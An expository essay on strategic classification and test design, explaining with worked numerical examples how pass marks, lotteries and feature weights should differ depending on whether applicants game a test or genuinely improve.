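# Designing Tests for Agents Who Can Game Them or Improve

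## Gaming a test and improving what it measures

A test that decides who gets a job, a loan or a school place changes the behaviour of the people who take it. Economists and computer scientists have built a theory of how to design such tests when test-takers know the rule and can respond to it. Much of that theory depends on whether a response changes the quality the test is meant to measure or only the person's result.

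Two applicants seek a programming job at a firm whose software screens CVs for keywords. Neither knows the database language in the advertisement. One lists it on the CV anyway, while the other learns it in a course before listing it. The software gives both the same score. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, draws nearly the same contrast and explains that gaming can give the employer more false positives (accepted people who cannot do the work), while improvement can add true positives.

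Suppose that the course and the rewriting take the same effort. Applicants who do either then have the same incentive, do the same amount, and reach the same score. Qiu and Shan (2025) make this assumption in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, so the test-taker's incentives are identical in their two settings and only the employer's interest in the result differs. A rule that suits one population can therefore be wrong for the other, and the employer cannot tell from the scores alone which population it has.

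### The principal, the agent and the rule

The principal designs the test and decides based on its result. The agent takes the test and wants to pass. The agent's attributes are measurable qualities, written as a point x with one coordinate for each quality, and the agent starts at x0. The principal cannot see x0 and knows only how starting points are distributed across the population. An agent is qualified if its true attributes meet the principal's real criteria, which may differ from what the test requires.

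Gaming is a costly change in an agent's apparent attributes that leaves the true ones at x0. Some papers call it manipulation or falsification. Improvement, which Qiu and Shan call investment, is a costly change in the true attributes. Passing is worth 1 to the agent, and changing attributes by one unit costs η (the cost rate), so no agent will change them by more than 1/η.

Suppose a job requires a true skill of 70 on a scale of 100, and the firm sets its pass mark at 70. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant and each added point costs 0.1, so nobody adds more than ten points. An applicant who starts at 72 does nothing and passes. One who starts at 65 adds five points at a cost of 0.5 and passes, which leaves him better off. One who starts at 55 would need fifteen points at a cost of 1.5, so he does nothing and fails. All of this holds whether the points come from a course or from a better-worded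 CV.

For the firm, the two cases differ in whether the middle applicant is qualified. If he gamed the test, his skill is still 65 and he is a false positive, meaning an accepted agent who is not qualified at the moment of decision. If he improved, his skill is now 70 and hiring him is correct.

The theory measures every test against the first best, the outcome with no errors. This outcome depends on whether agents game the test or improve. If they game it, the first best is to accept all and only the agents who were qualified at the start, here the applicant at 72. If they improve, it is to accept all and only those who were qualified at the start or for whom passing is worth what it takes to become qualified, which adds the applicant at 65. The pass mark of 70 achieves the first best under improvement but not under gaming.

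When a principal cannot reach the first best, the choice of test depends on which errors do more harm. Qiu and Shan mostly study a principal who accepts no unqualified agents and, subject to that, as many qualified ones as possible. They justify this priority by arguing that in hiring and regulation, a wrong acceptance often does far more harm than a wrong rejection. A principal who minds both errors equally may prefer a different test.

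The other ingredient is the order of moves, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) put in its standard form in *Strategic Classification*. The two players are Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule f that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible input. Contestant starts at x, reads the rule, and moves to the point y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the move. This choice is called the best response. Since acceptance raises the outcome from −1 to +1, Contestant moves only if the cost is below 2. Qiu and Shan rescale the prize to 1. They also let an agent move when the cost equals the prize, which affects only agents on the borderline.

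Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a strategy and the second responds to it. Once committed, the firm cannot change the rule after seeing the scores. An applicant spends three months on a course because he expects the firm to honour the mark it announced. Commitment also lets the firm work out how applicants would best respond to each rule it might publish, and choose the rule whose consequences it prefers.

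Hardt and colleagues argue for publishing the rule because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Still, it is a strong assumption that agents know the rule and respond optimally, since real applicants will often misjudge both the rule and their own costs.

In this framework, gaming and improvement differ formally only in where the principal checks the agent's quality. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two error measures. For an agent who moves from x to x′, the classical measure counts an error when the decision at x′ disagrees with the agent's quality at x, while the improvement-aware measure uses the quality at x′ instead.

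### What makes a change an improvement

Hardt and colleagues open with a school that could select pupils by the number of books in their homes, because studies have found that this number correlates highly with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the correlation then weakens. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

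Buying books that go unread is gaming because it does not cause a child to do better. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define the distinction in these causal terms. A response is improvement if it causes a rise in the quality that the principal cares about, and gaming if it changes the principal's prediction without changing that quality.

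The paper's running example is a software company that gives applicants credit for contributing to open-source projects. An applicant who pads his record becomes a better programmer if contributing builds skill, but learns nothing if skilled programmers simply contribute more. Contributions and skill would be correlated in the company's past data in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention or knowledge from another source.

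Miller and colleagues proved that a principal cannot avoid this causal problem. A procedure that always found a rule inducing improvement, whenever one existed, could be applied once to each pair of linked variables to determine which causes the other. Observational data cannot in general settle that question. The proof assumes that acting on a cause can always raise its effect, at least on average. Good incentives are still possible, since experiments can settle causal questions, but a principal who claims to reward improvement is making a causal claim, knowingly or not.

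Whether a rule encourages gaming or improvement depends on which feature the agent changes, so checking only whether the features that the rule uses are causes can mislead. An exam mark does not cause knowledge of chemistry, yet exams make people study, because for many of them studying is the easiest way to get a higher mark.

Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which a cause X raises the quality Y, Y raises a visible signal Z, and the rule scores only Z. The agent can change X and Z, and a term in its cost function, C12, links the two changes. C12 is negative when changing X and Z together has a lower cost than changing them separately. The average change in quality is −C12. If C12 is −0.5, quality rises by half a unit, even though the rule does not score X. If C12 is +0.5, quality falls by half a unit because agents reduce X as they raise Z.

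Their definition classifies a rule as incentivising improvement if average quality rises and as incentivising gaming otherwise, so a rule that nobody responds to oddly counts as incentivising gaming. For individual agents, it works better to define improvement plainly, by whether their true attributes changed.

Some models do not separate features that cause outcomes from features that only signal them. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after agents change their features, so an applicant who acquires new features also acquires the success rate of the people who already had them. This is reasonable for coursework or professional training, and they note that the assumption fits substantive credentials better than mere signals. In the school example, it would imply that the family with the full attic has the same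 prospects as families who read.

Many agents can game a test a little and also improve a little. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan applicant who can shift spending between credit cards, which doesn't affect the risk of default, or take a money-management course, which may reduce it. In the paper's linear model, each feature is either a gaming feature or an improvement feature. The bank sees the new value of every feature, but only changes to improvement features alter the applicant's true position.

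Suppose the bank adds up two features and requires a total of 8, and an applicant starts at 3 on each. Two more units of either feature bring the visible total to 8. The true total also rises to 8 if those units come from the course, but it stays at 6 if they come from card-juggling.

### Cases near the line

Miller and colleagues cite empirical evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds plausible that an employee who arrives on time gets more done. If the employer uses punctuality as a stand-in for productivity, an employee who responds to the reward by becoming punctual is still gaming, even though the change in punctuality is real.

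Cramming is a different problem, because the student does know the material on the day of the test but may soon forget it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes fading skills with a retention factor, the share of an attribute that survives from one period to the next. Twenty points of learning still contribute about twelve points after ten periods if the factor is 0.95, but only about 0.02 points if it is 0.5.

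The crammer is qualified and has improved under the definition of a false positive given above, because that definition checks quality at the moment of decision. But a medical school that examines students in June and sends them onto the wards in September would want to check in September. Students who study honestly can also forget. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) includes a model of agents who never manipulate but do forget, and whose qualifications can slip back towards their starting level if they put in too little effort.

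A lasting gain in test scores is not always an improvement in what the test measures. A student who learns to eliminate wrong options and manage their time may keep that skill for years, and it raises every later multiple-choice score without improving their knowledge of chemistry. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) uses a classroom example in which studying carries over to later tests and copied answers do not, but it also notes that undesirable kinds of effort can accumulate in the same way. Whether exam technique is undesirable depends on who set the exam. A chemistry department would call it gaming, but an employer who needs people to sort emergency calls under time pressure might value a candidate's ability to pace themselves.

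A bank can raise its liquidity ratio by buying liquid assets shortly before its reporting date and selling them shortly after. Qiu and Shan count such a temporary change as manipulation and a change that the bank maintains as investment. The bank does own the assets on the reporting date, so its report is accurate for that day. But the ratio compares liquid assets with the cash that would drain away over thirty days of stress, and assets sold after one day do little to cover that.

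The line between gaming and improvement therefore depends on whether the change lasts as long as the principal relies on it and whether the principal values what changed, both of which lie outside the act itself. Miller and colleagues add that people tend to hear the words as moral verdicts, usually judged from the point of view of whoever runs the system. For Hardt and colleagues, gaming includes methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, while Huang and colleagues use the word interchangeably with cheating. The definition by true attributes covers both uses and doesn't settle whether the agent is to blame.

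### From strategic classification to improvement

Hardt and colleagues (2016) treated every response as gaming and asked how well a principal could still classify. They found efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy for a family of costs they call separable. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

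Kleinberg and Raghavan then separated effort that improves the underlying quality from effort that only changes the measured features, and asked which rules encourage the first kind. Miller and colleagues followed with a causal account, Harris and colleagues studied repeated tests, and Ahmadi and colleagues studied mixed agents. More recently, in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) asked how agents who improve affect learning a rule from examples. They found that learning is sometimes easier than when agents cannot respond, and sometimes harder than when agents only game. Cohen and colleagues (2023) examined how to give several tests to the same agent, and compared giving gaming agents all the tests at once with giving them one after another in a fixed order. Qiu and Shan extended that framework to random orders and compared agents who game with agents who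 improve. They returned to the subject in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*.

A principal who expects agents to game a test or improve must make three choices. The first is whether to set the pass mark at the real requirement or above it. The second is how much weight to give each measured feature, which matters when some are easier to fake than others. The third, when there are several tests, is the procedure for giving them. A firm can read the CV and hold the interview on the same occasion, or do one and then the other. Doing them in turn may let a candidate satisfy each without ever satisfying both at once.

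## One test with one pass mark

Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100 and the real requirement is 50. As in the hiring example, passing is worth 1 and each point an agent adds to its score subtracts 0.1 from that, so an agent will add at most ten points. If agents game the test, the right pass mark is 60. An agent who starts at 50 will fake the ten points needed to pass, but one who starts at 49 would need eleven, so it won't try. The agents who reach 60 are therefore exactly those who were qualified at the start. If agents improve, the right pass mark is 50. Agents who start between 40 and 50 will raise their scores to 50, and everyone who passes will be qualified by then.

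Each mark achieves the first best in its own case and goes wrong in the other.

| Pass mark | Agents game | Agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Everyone from 40 up passes; those who started between 40 and 50 are false positives | Everyone from 40 up passes and is qualified (first best) |
| 60 | Everyone from 50 up passes and was qualified at the start (first best) | Only those from 50 up pass; those between 40 and 50 stay unqualified, though a mark of 50 would have drawn them up |

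If starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and agents game the test, a pass mark of 50 makes one in six accepted agents a false positive. If the agents improve instead, a pass mark of 60 excludes a tenth of the population, all of whom would have become qualified under a mark of 50.

When agents game the test, the right pass mark is the real requirement plus 1/η, so the principal has to know the cost rate η. If η is 0.08, agents can fake 12.5 points, and a mark of 60 admits everyone from 47.5 up. If η is 0.125, they can fake only eight, and qualified agents between 50 and 52 fail. A principal that refuses to accept anyone unqualified must set its mark for the lowest cost rate it thinks possible. When agents improve instead, the mark stays at 50 whatever the cost rate. For tests with two criteria, Qiu and Shan raise the thresholds in the same way to offset gaming, and call such tests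 stringent.

### When the scale is too short

The principal can set a mark of 60 only because the scale extends far enough above 50. If scores ran only from 45 to 55, the highest possible mark would be 55. An agent at 45 could fake that score for exactly 1, so everyone would pass wherever the principal set the mark.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for agents who can game it, on scales of any length. Its main example is car emissions, where manufacturers fitted "defeat devices" that cut emissions only under test conditions. The emissions scale has a natural end at zero.

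In the model, the principal's gain from accepting an agent is the agent's true score minus the requirement. If the requirement is 50, accepting an agent at 52 gains two points and accepting one at 48 loses two. This principal will tolerate a few near misses, unlike one that refuses every unqualified agent. The agent knows the test and can secretly present any score on the scale, but loses more the further that score is from the true one. The test can assign any probability of acceptance to each presented score, so pass-fail rules are a special case.

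The main result needs two assumptions about the cost of faking. First, faking a long way in one step must cost no more than doing it in two, which holds when every point costs the same. Second, faking from the requirement up to the top of the scale must cost at least as much as faking from the requirement down to the bottom, unless faking to the top already costs as much as the prize is worth.

Two numbers then describe an optimal test: an operational standard ŝ, set above the real requirement, and a top probability p. An agent who presents ŝ or more gets in with probability p. For an agent who presents a lower score s, the probability is

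p − (cost of faking from s up to ŝ),

or zero if that is negative.

On the scale from 45 to 55, with scores spread evenly and a rate of 0.1 per point, the optimal values are ŝ = 55 and p = 1. An agent who presents a score of s therefore passes with probability 1 − 0.1 × (55 − s).

| True score | Chance if presented honestly | Cost of faking 55 | Actual chance of acceptance | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
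| 46 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 48 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 52 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 55 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every agent below 55 is indifferent between presenting the true score and faking 55, because the gain from the extra chance exactly equals the loss from faking. In the model, indifferent agents do what is best for the principal, so the qualified ones fake and the unqualified ones don't. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, meaning faking that raises the chances of qualified agents without changing those of unqualified agents.

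A test that depends on ties seems fragile, but the principal can fix half of the problem by slightly lowering the chances it offers for scores between 50 and 55. An agent at 52 who is offered 0.65 for honesty would rather fake 55 and net 0.7. The unqualified agents remain exactly indifferent, so the principal still depends on them to stay honest when faking would leave them equally well off.

This test accepts all of the qualified half and a quarter of the unqualified half, mostly those close to 50. One accepted agent in five is unqualified, compared with one in two under any plain pass mark. The principal's payoff is the sum of how far each accepted agent's true score is above or below 50. The test achieves five sixths of the payoff the principal could get by seeing true scores. A plain pass mark gives a payoff of zero, because it accepts everyone and the gains and losses cancel. If all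 agents presented their true scores to the same test, it would achieve two thirds, because many qualified agents would lose the draw.

### High, intermediate and low costs

The form of the optimal test depends on how costly it is to fake a score at the top of the scale. Costs are high if faking a top score would cost an agent who just meets the requirement at least as much as the prize is worth. They are high on the scale from 0 to 100, where faking from 50 to 100 costs 5. The principal sets p = 1 and ŝ = 60, the score at which faking from 50 costs exactly as much as the prize is worth. This test reaches the first best, as does a plain pass mark of 60.

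The scale from 45 to 55 is an intermediate case. An agent at 50 can reach the top for 0.5, so no available standard keeps all unqualified agents from faking. The principal uses the highest available standard and offers the unqualified agents just enough of a chance to make honesty as good as faking.

Costs can be low in this sense only if the average agent falls short of the requirement. Suppose low scores are common on the same scale, and the agents above 47 average exactly 50. Faking from 47 to 55 costs 0.8, and the optimal p falls to 0.8. Even an agent with a top score is now rejected one time in five. If the principal raised p a little, it would accept agents above 47 slightly more often, which gains nothing because they average 50. It would also accept some agents below 47, which is a loss. When faking costs nothing, no test of this kind is informative, and the principal accepts everyone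 or no one depending on the average.

Raising the cost of faking helps the principal until the principal reaches the first best. The effect on agents changes direction twice. When the cost is low, raising it lets the principal accept more agents. In the intermediate range, raising it only reduces the chances that the principal must offer to low scorers. When the cost is high, raising it further lowers the standard. At 0.2 a point, for example, the pass mark on the long scale drops from 60 to 55, and only agents between 50 and 55 have to fake.

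### Why an honest test does worse

The best test makes qualified people fake, which the revelation principle suggests should be unnecessary. Under this basic result in mechanism design, anything a principal can achieve with a rule that people lie to can also be achieved with one under which they tell the truth. The usual proof builds the lie into the rule, which here would mean treating a presented 50 as a 55, so that qualified agents could be honest and still get in.

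This fails because the expense of faking, which qualified agents also bear, is what keeps unqualified agents out. Under the old rule, an agent at 48 would have had to pay 0.7 to pass. Under the new rule, the same agent needs to fake only two points, at a cost of 0.2, and gets the other five for free. Sparing qualified agents the expense therefore removes the barrier. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that every optimal test in their model induces at least this much faking. The principle does hold when only two scores are possible, because there is then no intermediate score for agents to reach by faking.

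Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) later recovered a broader version of the principle in *Score-based mechanisms* by treating presenting a score as an action, like effort at work. The agent truthfully reports his type to the principal, which doesn't itself reduce his payoff. The principal then tells him which score to present, and that score may be false.

Few public bodies could give such advice. For example, some families use false addresses to get into popular schools, but a school could hardly tell parents which false address to submit. The school might instead use only rules under which nobody gains by faking. On the scale from 45 to 55, the best such rule achieves two thirds of the full value instead of five sixths.

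### What detection adds

Suppose the principal, who makes the decision, can see how much faking has taken place. If it commits to its decisions in advance, it can reach the first best by announcing that it will reject whenever there is faking. Detection is harder to use when one body runs the test and another decides. An agency that publishes grades for buyers, for example, cannot order them to reject anyone. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that it can instead design grades that lose their value when the agent fakes, an effect they call devaluation.

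This example illustrates their three-grade test with made-up numbers. A manufacturer submits 100 batches, 30 sound and 70 faulty. A buyer gains 1 from a sound batch and loses 1 on a faulty one, and passing off a faulty batch as sound costs the manufacturer nothing. Without detection, the buyer would reject everything. The agency gives grade A to 20 sound batches, B to the other ten sound batches and ten faulty ones, and C to the remaining 60. The buyer breaks even on grade B and is therefore willing to accept it, so the manufacturer sells 40 batches.

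If the manufacturer passes off even a few faulty batches as sound, too many of them land in grade B, and the buyer, who can see this, refuses every B. The manufacturer's best attempt is to pass off 30 faulty batches. Twenty of those get an A, so the buyer just breaks even on grade A, and the manufacturer again sells 40. Even though faking is free, the manufacturer gains nothing from it and may as well be honest. The buyer then gains 20 out of a possible 30.

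With two kinds of batch, the ideal test has a continuous range of passing grades, but Perez-Richet and Skreta calculate that three grades achieve at least 80% of its value. When scores vary continuously and faking is easy, a test that combines devaluation with productive falsification also beats the best test without detection. These results depend on one agent owning all the batches. If each came from a different small firm, no firm's faking would noticeably lower the value of a B, and the deterrent would largely disappear.

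### A pass mark for agents who improve

Lotteries help against gaming because they give unqualified agents a reason not to fake. When agents improve instead, the principal wants them to change, so a lottery should be judged by how much improvement it produces. If the requirement is 50 and the principal cares only whether agents are qualified, a plain pass mark of 50 achieves the first best. The problem is harder when the principal values every further point.

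Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, study this case and prove that a pass-fail rule beats every lottery under three conditions. The effort of improving must grow with the square of the distance, the principal's gain must rise in proportion to the final score, and agents must not become more common at higher scores, counting from the lowest score at which reaching the requirement is worthwhile for the agent. Under these conditions, the pass-fail rule beats lotteries even though it gives an agent who starts above the pass mark no reason to improve. If the chance of acceptance kept rising with the score, an agent at 70 would have a reason to reach 75.

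A lottery pushes agents at the top to improve. But it also turns away some agents who have already made the effort, and the weaker reward leads others lower down to give up. When there are at least as many agents lower down as higher up, these losses outweigh the gain.

The best pass mark in this model is above the real requirement. Suppose that ten points of improvement again cost 1, which under the squared cost means that five points cost only 0.25. If the principal raises the mark by one point, it gains a point from every agent who climbs to the mark, and it loses the agents who had only just been willing to climb. Each lost agent would have been worth the difference between the mark and 50. At the best mark t, the two effects balance:

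(t − 50) × f(t − 10) = F(t) − F(t − 10),

where f(t − 10) is the density of agents at the point where they give up, and F(t) − F(t − 10) is the share of agents who climb.

With an even spread of starting scores, the best mark is 60. The best mark is also 60 for gaming agents whose cost is 0.1 a point, but in that case it offsets faked points rather than getting agents to improve more. If the number of agents halves with every ten points, the best mark is about 57, because raising the mark loses more agents at the bottom. As the cost of improving rises, the best mark falls towards 50. Agents who start close to the mark benefit, because the lower mark saves them more than the higher cost per point adds.

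The condition on how common agents are suits selective tests, where the requirement lies in the upper tail. It does not hold for a driving test that most candidates can already pass, if ability follows a bell curve and the requirement lies well below the peak. Agents then become more common just above the requirement, so the proof no longer applies.

### What the qualified have to pay

In the gaming example, a mark of 60 produces no errors, but qualified agents who start between 50 and 60 spend 0.5 on average, half the value of passing, to look better than they are. An agent at exactly 50 spends the full value of passing. In an illustration by Perez-Richet and Skreta, agents can lose more than half of what they would have had if the principal could see the truth, while the principal loses nothing.

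*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general objection. It defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance must bear to get it. For a broad class of costs, it proves that when an institution raises its threshold above the naive one and becomes more accurate against gaming, the social burden always rises.

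The example shows how the trade-off works, again with an even spread of starting scores and 0.1 a point.

| Pass mark | False positives, as a share of all agents | Average burden on qualified agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 55 | 5% | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0% | 0.1 |

Raising the pass mark from 50 to 55 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the burden. Removing the other half adds three times as much burden, because a higher mark makes more of the qualified people fake and makes each of them fake further. This supports the view of Milli and colleagues that an institution should often choose a threshold between the two extremes. Their example is an aid organisation after a disaster, where people in real need may find it very hard to change how they look on paper, but every false claim uses up scarce aid.

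They also point out that people need time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, shared ways to game Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. While people are still learning, an institution could start with the naive threshold and raise it gradually as the methods spread.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If two groups have the same qualifications but each change costs one group κ times as much, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs, so it grows as the threshold rises. A gap also appears when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower measured scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they assumed a fixed cost for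 each point, the gap in burden widened as the lending threshold rose. The actual size of the gap is unknown because nobody measured what a point costs a borrower.

No single raised mark is right for two groups if faking costs one more than the other. Suppose faking costs one group 0.2 a point, so its members can fake only five points. A mark of 60 then rejects its qualified members between 50 and 55, while a mark of 55 admits unqualified members of the other group from 45 up.

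The seriousness of the objection depends on whether agents game the test or improve. Milli and colleagues assume pure gaming, and they allow that the burden might be acceptable if the rule also led unqualified people to improve. When agents improve and the principal only needs them to be qualified, the right mark is 50, so agents already above it need no extra effort and the problem does not arise. It returns when the principal raises the mark to get agents to improve further. Augias and Perez-Richet show that a planner who also counts the burden on agents would still use a pass-fail rule, but with a lower mark than the principal would choose.

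When agents can game the test, the lottery can at least protect qualified people who refuse to fake. On the scale from 0 to 100, a plain pass mark of 60 rejects an honest agent who scores 52. Perez-Richet and Skreta's test passes the same agent with probability 0.2, which equals the net gain he would have made by faking, and still rejects everyone who presents a score below 50. The principal loses nothing if the other agents behave as before, so the lottery seems the better choice wherever some applicants are known to be honest.

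### When places are scarce

So far the principal could accept everyone who met its standard. Suppose now that it has places for only 30 of every 100 applicants, that starting scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that gaming costs every applicant 0.1 a point. A pass mark of 80 fills the places exactly, admitting everyone who started at 70 or above. Since the cost is the same for everyone, gaming doesn't change who gets in. But a third of those admitted started between 70 and 80, and on average they spent half the value of their place on gaming.

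Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, consider a principal who wants to give the places to the best applicants and also cares about the applicants' welfare, including what they spend on faking. They show that when there are many places and many applicants, the best rule randomizes around the cutoff.

One such rule in the example rejects everyone who scores 65 or below, accepts everyone who scores 75 or above, and raises the chance of acceptance by 0.1 for each point in between. It fills the same number of places as the strict cutoff. Nobody gains by faking, since each faked point costs 0.1 and adds 0.1 to the chance of success. About one place in 24 goes to a different applicant than under the strict cutoff, and that applicant is on average 3.3 points weaker than the one replaced. In return, applicants spend nothing on faking. Li and Qiu note that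 this fits Krishna and colleagues' finding from Turkey that allocating some college seats at random, especially among lower-scoring students, would reduce students' stress.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's test, a lottery reduces the number of unqualified agents who get in. The lottery here makes the selection slightly worse but saves the applicants effort, so a principal that cared only about selecting the best would not use it.

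Li and Qiu's general theorem divides applicants into ranges of true quality. In some ranges, the chance of winning under a strict ranking rises too slowly to make faking worthwhile, so the principal ranks people strictly. Where the chance rises fast enough to make faking worthwhile, the principal can either keep the strict ranking and let people fake, or flatten the odds until nobody wants to. They prove that it is never optimal to flatten the odds partway and leave a little faking.

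When many applicants compete for a single prize, such as a prestigious fellowship, the top applicants do most of the faking. With 100 applicants and a strict ranking, someone at the 90th percentile has about three chances in 100,000 of being the best, so an extra point hardly helps. Someone at the 99th percentile has a 37% chance and a strong reason to fake. As the number of applicants grows, the best rule approaches winner-takes-all for almost everyone. Yet Li and Qiu prove that a pure winner-takes-all contest remains worse by a margin that never shrinks to zero. The few applicants near the top put great effort into overtaking one another. Choosing among them partly at random would avoid much of that effort with little loss of quality, since they are all nearly equally good.

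These results all assume that the effort is wasted. Augias and Perez-Richet find that when applicants really improve, the pass-fail rule is still optimal with limited places, and the only change is a higher pass mark. In the example with 30 places, the mark is again 80. Applicants who started between 70 and 80 still work to reach it, but now they really are at 80 when the principal accepts them.

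## Weighting features that can be gamed or improved

Many tests lead to a graded decision rather than a pass or fail. A lender uses a credit score to set an interest rate, and a search engine uses a website's text to rank it. The principal must then choose how much weight to give each measured feature. The right weights depend on whether agents game the features or improve them, and on whether the principal wants to estimate quality or raise it.

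### How far to trust a score that people game

Suppose a college sets the size of each scholarship by estimating the applicant's preparation from a test score alone. If nobody gamed the test, scores would measure preparation exactly, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. But applicants want a high estimate, and they can learn tricks that raise their scores without improving their preparation. Half of them have a tutor. The effort of adding d points to a score, measured in points of the estimate, is d²/60 with a tutor and d²/20 without one, so each additional point takes more effort than the last.

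The college announces a weight b, which is how many points its estimate rises for each extra point of score. Applicants add points until the next one would take more effort than a rise of b in the estimate is worth to them. Those with a tutor add 30b points and the others add 10b. The college can calculate the average inflation, 20b, and subtract it, but it cannot remove the difference between the two groups because it cannot tell a well-prepared applicant from a tutored one.

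This is a simple case of the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022). In that model, an agent's "natural action" is the score it would get without gaming, and its "gaming ability" is how easily it can inflate that score. The principal uses a linear rule to estimate the natural action and wants the estimates to be as close to it as possible.

Two kinds of error pull against each other. Unequal gaming moves each estimate up or down by 10b² points: the weight determines how much applicants inflate their scores, and then multiplies the inflation again when the college forms its estimate. A weight below 1 also pulls every estimate towards the average, which typically puts it off by 10(1 − b) points. The mean squared error is

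100 × [(1 − b)² + b⁴],

and its square root is the typical error in the table.

| Weight b | Error from unequal gaming | Error from the low weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.59 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.68 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A college that had only ever seen honest scores would choose a weight of 1. The test would then be no more useful than having no test, even after the college subtracted the average inflation. If the college re-estimated the weight from the inflated scores, it would get 0.5. Applicants would then game less, and the next two estimates would be 0.8 and 0.61. The estimates settle at 0.68, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point because when the college uses 0.68, that is the best weight for the scores it then receives.

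They prove that the principal should set the weight even lower, to 0.59 in this example. At the fixed point, the college already makes the best use of the scores it gets, so lowering the weight slightly makes that use only a little worse. But it also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, and this gain outweighs the small loss. When gaming ability is unrelated to preparation, the best weight is always between 79% and 100% of the fixed-point weight, and it moves towards 79% as gaming gets easier or more unequal.

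The best weight and the accuracy of the estimate can depend heavily on how gaming ability relates to quality. Well-prepared students may also have more access to tutors. Gaming then partly stretches the scale, which the college can undo, so the estimate suffers less. (In a more extreme case, called productive falsification, the qualified fake and the unqualified don't, and gaming helps the principal.) But online sellers who buy fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products, and their gaming narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers. If this gaming is mild, the best weight can be above 1, which widens the gap again, though it is still below the weight at any positive fixed point. In an extreme case of this kind, the fixed point does barely better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is nearly perfect.

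### Why unequal gaming does the damage

If every applicant had a tutor, each would add 30 points at a weight of 1. The college would subtract 30 from every score and know everyone's preparation exactly. Applicants would game the test more than before, but the estimates would not suffer. Admissions become less accurate because some students have better access to test preparation than others. Frankel and Kartik stress that studying to the test does not by itself have this effect.

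Likewise, a raised pass mark offsets gaming exactly only if faking is equally hard for everyone. With a graded score, the principal can also make gaming less rewarding for everyone, which narrows the gap between those who are good at it and those who aren't.

Free tutoring for all would therefore give the college perfect estimates, but each applicant would spend 15 points' worth of effort on gaming, compared with an average of 3.5 under the best rule when only half have tutors. The college in this model cares only about accuracy. Frankel and Kartik note that a principal who also cared about wasted effort, such as a government setting the rules for a benefit, would choose a lower weight than the most accurate one.

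When scores have a maximum, subtracting a constant does not always correct for gaming, even if all applicants are equally able to game. If many applicants can fake the maximum score, they remain tied after the subtraction. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model of this kind that making the rule less sensitive to the score still helps.

The case for a low weight also weakens if the principal values gaming ability itself. A college might think a talent for cramming predicts later exam results. If the college in the scholarship example wants to estimate a mixture of preparation and gaming ability, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the mixture, because heavier gaming makes the score more informative about gaming ability. The recommendation can also reverse if the principal benefits directly from higher scores, as an employer does when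 the test is a piece of useful work.

### Keeping to the lower weight

The weight of 0.59 is hard to keep to. Once applicants have responded to it, their scores contain relatively little gaming, so the best weight for reading them is 0.74. Switching to that weight then would cut the college's typical error from 5.4 points to 5.1. But if applicants expected 0.74, they would game more, and the error would rise to 6.1. The college therefore benefits from the lower weight only if applicants believe it will not switch.

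Competition makes this harder. One college among many has little influence on how much students prepare for a common entrance test. If it gives the test less weight than the scores deserve, its own estimates get worse, and students go on preparing for the other colleges. Frankel and Kartik therefore take the fixed point as a prediction of how a competitive market will behave, and suggest that more competition among colleges could make admissions less accurate. A dominant search engine is in a better position to give a feature less weight, because websites adapt to its ranking in particular.

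Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies another way to commit to a low weight on a feature. An intermediary sees several features of each agent, combines them into one score and publishes only the score. The main example is the FICO credit score, which consumers can game by spreading their spending over more cards. The lender would like to correct for this afterward, but it can't reweight the features because it sees only the score.

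The lender can still adjust its response to the score as a whole, so if every feature had too little weight, it would react more strongly to the score. The intermediary can therefore underweight some features only if it overweights others by amounts that keep the lender's best guess equal to the score. This is impossible with a single feature, because any linear score that uses the feature also reveals it.

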